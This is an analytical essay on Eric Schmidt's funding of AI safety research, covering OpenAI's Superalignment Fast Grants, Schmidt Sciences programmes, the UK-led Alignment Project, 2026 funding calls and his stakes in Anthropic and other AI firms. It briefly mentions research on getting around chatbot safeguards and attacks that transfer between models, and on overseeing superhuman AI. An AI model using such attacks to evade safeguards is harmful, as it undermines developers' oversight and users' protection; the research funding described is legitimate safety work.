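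### OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

In December 2023, seven weeks after the AI Safety Fund's announcement, OpenAI launched a $10 million grant programme "in partnership with Eric Schmidt". It was for work on "superalignment", OpenAI's word for keeping AI systems under control once they are much smarter than people, which is a more distant problem than the fund addressed. Developers currently train models partly on human judgements of their answers, but OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no human could reliably judge to be safe or dangerous.

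The programme offered $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers. Graduate students could win a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half for living costs and half for computing and research. Applicants needed no experience in the field. OpenAI was especially interested in whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model, how to understand a model's internal workings, and how AI could help people check the work of other AI systems.

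OpenAI took the applications and promised decisions within four weeks of the 18 February 2024 deadline. There was no outside administrator like Meridian, so OpenAI itself chose which outsiders would work on its own research problem, partly with Schmidt's money.

Schmidt's share of the $10 million is not public. Best of AI, summarising a TechCrunch report, describes it only as "a portion". In *Superalignment Fast Grants*, published on For Our Posterity, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the programme at OpenAI, thanked Schmidt for his support but gave no figure. Tax records don't settle the amount either. None of the Schmidt foundation's largest 2024 grants, as listed by Granted AI, mentions superalignment, but the list would omit smaller payments, and Schmidt could have paid by another route. Even a tenth of the $10 million would have matched his side's recorded gift to the AI Safety Fund.

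The team behind the grants, which had about 25 people, was short-lived. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, the month both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the company's computing power over four years but never fulfilled the pledge, Fortune (2024) reported. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*.

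Under OpenAI's timetable, applicants were due to hear back by mid-March, two months before the team closed. It is unclear how much of the $10 million OpenAI paid out, or who followed the grantees' work afterwards. Grantees who had already been paid could continue their research, but the researchers best placed to use the results at OpenAI had lost their team, and Schmidt had no evident say in the closure.

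### Schmidt Sciences' AI Safety Science programme

Schmidt's own organisation, Schmidt Sciences, ran his next programme. In February 2025 it announced $10 million for 27 projects, an average of about $370,000 each, on methods for testing language models and making them less likely to cause harm. Michael Belinsky, who led the programme, said that philanthropy, governments and commercial labs were all underfunding the field.

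OpenAI still took part by supplying access to its models through its API, which lets researchers run large numbers of queries automatically, according to Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025). The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, supplied computing power.

One of the grantees, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, sits on OpenAI's board. The programme therefore relied on OpenAI for model access while funding the research of one of its directors. That looks awkward, but Kolter is an odd choice for anyone hoping to flatter the company, because in 2023 he published research on how to get around the safeguards in ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. His new project studies "adversarial transfer", in which an attack designed for one model also works on others, according to Carnegie Mellon's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety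 Science Program*.

The other grantees also included critics, such as Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now works on its dangers, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who co-wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*.

### The Alignment Project

In July 2025 Schmidt Sciences became a founding backer of the Alignment Project, an international fund led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The other founding backers included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and two British public research funders. The fund started with £15 million. By February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and several others had joined, and the total had reached £27 million (about $36 million).

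OpenAI's £5.6 million was a fifth of that total and nearly half of the new money. The company said its contribution would not affect which projects won funding, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. Schmidt Sciences' share is not public.

The UK AI Security Institute runs the selection. It says it received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed full proposals, and 60 won. The Forum has explained far less clearly how the AI Safety Fund chose its 11 winners in 2025.

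Some people have more than one role, though. The field is small, and its leading experts are often also its leading applicants. Kolter and Bengio both joined the project's advisory board, which guides its strategy, according to Schmidt Sciences (2025). Both had received Schmidt money, and Kolter was on the board of a company that later became a large donor. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded, was among the 60 winners. The advisory board is separate from the reviewers, so this is not evidence of favouritism, but the institute does not mention in its summary of the process how it handled such ties.

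### Two calls in 2026

Schmidt Sciences made its largest offer in early 2026, in a call for proposals named Science of Trustworthy AI, which seems to be the AI Safety Science programme renamed. Applicants could ask for up to $1 million in one tier, or $1 million to $5 million or more in the other, over one to three years. A single $5 million grant would nearly equal the $5.2 million that the AI Safety Fund divided among 11 recipients.

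The call has three aims. The first is to explain why safety-trained models still learn goals that fail in unfamiliar situations, under pressure or in long conversations. The second is to develop better measurements and ways to change what a model learns, not only what it says. The third is to oversee systems with superhuman abilities and deal with the risks of AI systems interacting with each other. The third aim includes one of the questions that OpenAI's disbanded team had asked outsiders to study.

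Schmidt Sciences also warned applicants that new benchmarks would not be competitive without a credible argument that they measure what they are meant to. That standard is stricter than the one in the AI Safety Fund's 2024 calls, which asked for many new tests. Schmidt Sciences' staff and outside reviewers choose the projects, and grantees can get credits to use the labs' models.

Applicants were due to hear in summer 2026, but Schmidt Sciences does not appear to have announced the winners. According to the Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026), the programme's 2025 awards included $300,000 for Aylin Caliskan at the University of Washington, who is studying when language models reason towards a conclusion they already favour, as people often do.

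In June 2026 Schmidt Sciences returned to working directly with a lab. It joined Google DeepMind, the British research agency ARIA, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google's charitable arm in offering up to $10 million for research on what happens when large numbers of AI agents from different organisations interact. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) points out that most safety tests examine one model at a time, but groups of agents can behave in ways that no single agent does.

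Schmidt Sciences administers this call, but all the funders consider the applications, and any that pays for a project can attach its own conditions, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. Companies can take part but can't lead a project. The funders planned to decide in autumn 2026.

### Has Schmidt moved away from lab-run funds?

| Programme | Start | Who pays | Who chooses | What the labs supply |
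|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | October 2023 | Four labs and four philanthropic backers | Meridian, then the Forum | Money and expert advice |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | December 2023 | OpenAI and Schmidt | OpenAI | Money and administration |
| AI Safety Science | February 2025 | Schmidt Sciences | Schmidt Sciences | Access to OpenAI's models |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | Governments, charities and companies | UK AI Security Institute, with expert reviewers | Money and computing |
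| Science of Trustworthy AI call | Early 2026 | Schmidt Sciences | Schmidt Sciences and outside reviewers | Credits for using models |
| Multi-agent call | June 2026 | Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and partners | The funders | Money and a say in selection |

The table appears to show a shift from 2023, when Schmidt gave money to pools that labs had set up, to 2025 onwards, when his own charity or a government made most of the funding choices. None of the four later programmes left the selection to a lab alone.

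Part of the explanation may be that Schmidt Sciences did not exist until 2024, so Schmidt could not have used it for either of the 2023 gifts. But he was already choosing AI researchers through the AI2050 fellowships, which Schmidt Futures ran at the time, so in-house selection was not new to him when OpenAI disbanded its team.

The 2026 call with Google DeepMind is the best evidence that Schmidt Sciences has not deliberately pulled back from working with labs. It probably would not have organised a competition in which a lab helps choose safety research if it had concluded that labs should not do so. It also remains on the AI Safety Fund's list of supporters, even though the labs' own trade body now manages the fund. Schmidt Sciences seems to have broadened its safety funding rather than changed its principles, although Schmidt's side clearly has more control over its safety money than it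 had in 2023. The foundation's tax returns for 2025 and 2026 could change that conclusion if they show that it stopped paying into pooled funds run by labs, or that it gave them more.

### Schmidt's stakes in AI companies

Schmidt was an early investor in Anthropic. According to EconoTimes' *Eric Schmidt Joined Anthropic’s $124 Million Series A in 2021* (2026), the company named him among the investors in that round, its first large one, but did not disclose how much he contributed. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Eric Schmidt’s path to a $20 billion Anthropic windfall* that Schmidt knew Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, before the company existed.

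The size of the stake is less certain. The Straits Times' *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt’s 1% Anthropic stake* (2026), a Bloomberg story, puts it at around 1%, citing unnamed people who also said he had invested tens of millions of dollars. Schmidt and Anthropic declined to comment, and it is unclear whether he has sold any shares. The 1% figure is plausible because $20 million would have bought roughly 4% of the company at its reported 2021 valuation of $461 million, and later funding rounds would have diluted that.

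At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, a 1% stake is worth nearly $10 billion. On 26 October, Anthropic filed a registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to sell shares to the public, but it had not yet set a price (Anthropic, 2026). Investors had suggested a valuation of up to $2 trillion, which would make the stake worth about $20 billion, or around a quarter of Schmidt's fortune.

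These sums matter for the AI Safety Fund because, when the companies announced it in 2023, Schmidt already had a financial interest in at least one of the four labs whose products the grantees would test.

By October 2026, Schmidt's investments also included Reflection AI, World Labs and the French company Mistral AI, according to The Straits Times, which gives no dates or amounts. Reflection AI has run the Virology Capabilities Test on its Beam model. The test is the best-known product of a fund Schmidt helped pay for, so he has a stake in a company that uses the fund's work, though other developers use the test too.

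### The grants to Kyutai

The Schmidt foundation has also funded AI development directly. According to Granted AI, it gave Kyutai, an open-source AI research lab in Paris, $11 million in 2023 and $10.4 million in 2024. Kyutai was the foundation's second-largest recipient in both years. The first payment went towards an endowment and the second was for general support, so the lab had wide discretion over the money.

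These are charitable grants and don't give Schmidt shares in anything, but they help show his priorities. The foundation gave Kyutai more than 20 times its recorded payment to the AI Safety Fund, and about twice what Schmidt Sciences gave all 27 projects combined in the first AI Safety Science round.

Open-source AI is also in tension with some of the safety work. Outsiders can study an open model without a company's permission, which makes safety research easier, but they can also remove its safeguards. The AI Safety Fund's biosecurity call sought research on that problem. Schmidt can fund both without contradiction, but doing so suggests that he wants safety research to accompany the spread of AI rather than hold it back.

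### What Schmidt says about AI

Schmidt's public statements are consistent with this. Announcing the AI Safety Science grants in 2025, he said there was a risk that AI systems would act against human values and interests, but that "this risk is not inevitable". According to Oxford Sparks' *Two Oxford researchers selected for a 2025 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Research Fellowship* (2025), he called AI "underhyped", especially in its potential to benefit people, when Schmidt Sciences named new AI2050 fellows that November. The fellowships were worth more than $18 million, well above the first AI Safety Science round.

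More recently he complained that "our industry" does a terrible job of marketing its benefits, in remarks reported in TechRadar's *Google's former CEO thinks AI has a marketing problem*. By saying "our", Schmidt spoke as a member of the AI industry, which is a different position from that of a donor paying outsiders to examine it.

Schmidt's spending is better evidence of his views on international competition than these remarks. The foundation has run a Special Competitive Studies Project to strengthen America's long-term competitiveness as AI changes national security, the economy and society. Granted AI lists $13.4 million in expenses for it. Its stated purpose does not mention China, but China is the obvious rival in AI. Someone who wants the United States to stay ahead has a reason to prefer safety methods that don't require American labs to slow down.

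### Do his investments create a conflict of interest?

Schmidt has a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense, because he pays for research that could affect the value of companies he partly owns. It is much harder to establish whether that conflict has influenced any grant.

The suspicion is strongest about which research gets funded. All of these programmes mainly support technical work, such as better tests, monitoring and training methods. Labs can use the results to make their products more reliable and reassure customers. Anthropic, which advertises its concern for safety, may benefit more than most. An investor would be less keen on research into whether companies should delay a model or pay for the harm it causes. The 2026 multi-agent call excludes research that aims to advocate specific policies or legislation.

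There are innocent explanations for that focus. US law restricts lobbying with charitable money, and a science funder like Schmidt Sciences would be expected to support technical research whatever its founder owned. Schmidt's investments also give him a reason to want good safety work, since a disaster involving a frontier model could wipe out much of their value. That incentive applies to accidents that would hurt the companies, but it is weaker for harms that fall on other people and for risks that only slower development would reduce.

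Simple favouritism also doesn't explain the record well. Schmidt reportedly has a stake in Anthropic worth billions, but OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, worked more closely with his early programmes than any other lab did. Kolter's earlier attacks worked on Anthropic's Claude as well as on ChatGPT.

Schmidt's defenders could even argue that his closeness to the industry is useful. He knows the people who run the labs, and his charity has obtained model access and shared funding from them. The Google DeepMind call is the best example. Rohin Shah, who directs the company's work on the safety and alignment of advanced AI, told Heaven (2026), in *Google DeepMind is worried about what happens when millions of agents start*, that academics can look further ahead than researchers inside the labs. The company might otherwise have kept its money for such work in-house.

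This defence is easy to overstate. Schmidt's programmes mostly offered API access or credits, and any paying customer can query a model through an API. This access saves researchers money but doesn't let them see how a model works inside or test it without its safeguards. The labs' money can also be attracted without an investor, since OpenAI and Microsoft joined a fund that the British government leads.

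A rule against funders with stakes in AI would also exclude a lot of money. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of giving from Coefficient Giving, another large safety funder, depends on two stock-market listings. Requiring funders to disclose their holdings and keep investors out of grant decisions would be more practical.

### What evidence would settle the question?

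The most useful evidence would be the rejected proposals. If reviewers ranked projects that threatened the labs' interests highly and Schmidt Sciences still turned them down, that would suggest bias. If such projects were funded about as often as others with similar scores, the conflict of interest would look harmless. Researchers may not propose work they expect a funder to dislike, so the comparison would also need to cover which topics were included in the calls for proposals.

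The grant agreements would help too, because a right for a lab to review or delay results would be a warning sign, especially if grantees published criticism of OpenAI more readily than criticism of Anthropic. Schmidt Sciences says in its multi-agent call that its usual awards are a series of one-year gifts that depend on progress. It can therefore drop a project each year, so its reasons for ending any grant early would be worth knowing.

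One could test the claim about access by comparing what Schmidt's grantees received with what the labs give other researchers. Early access to unreleased models, or access to versions without safeguards, would support the claim, but ordinary credits would not.

Anthropic's listing could eventually allow a rough test of whether Schmidt's shares influence what his charity funds. If he sold them and the charity then began to fund different kinds of safety research, that would suggest some influence, although his views or the technology might have changed in the meantime. Outsiders may not learn of a sale, because US companies' ownership disclosures generally have to name only directors, top executives and holders of more than 5%.
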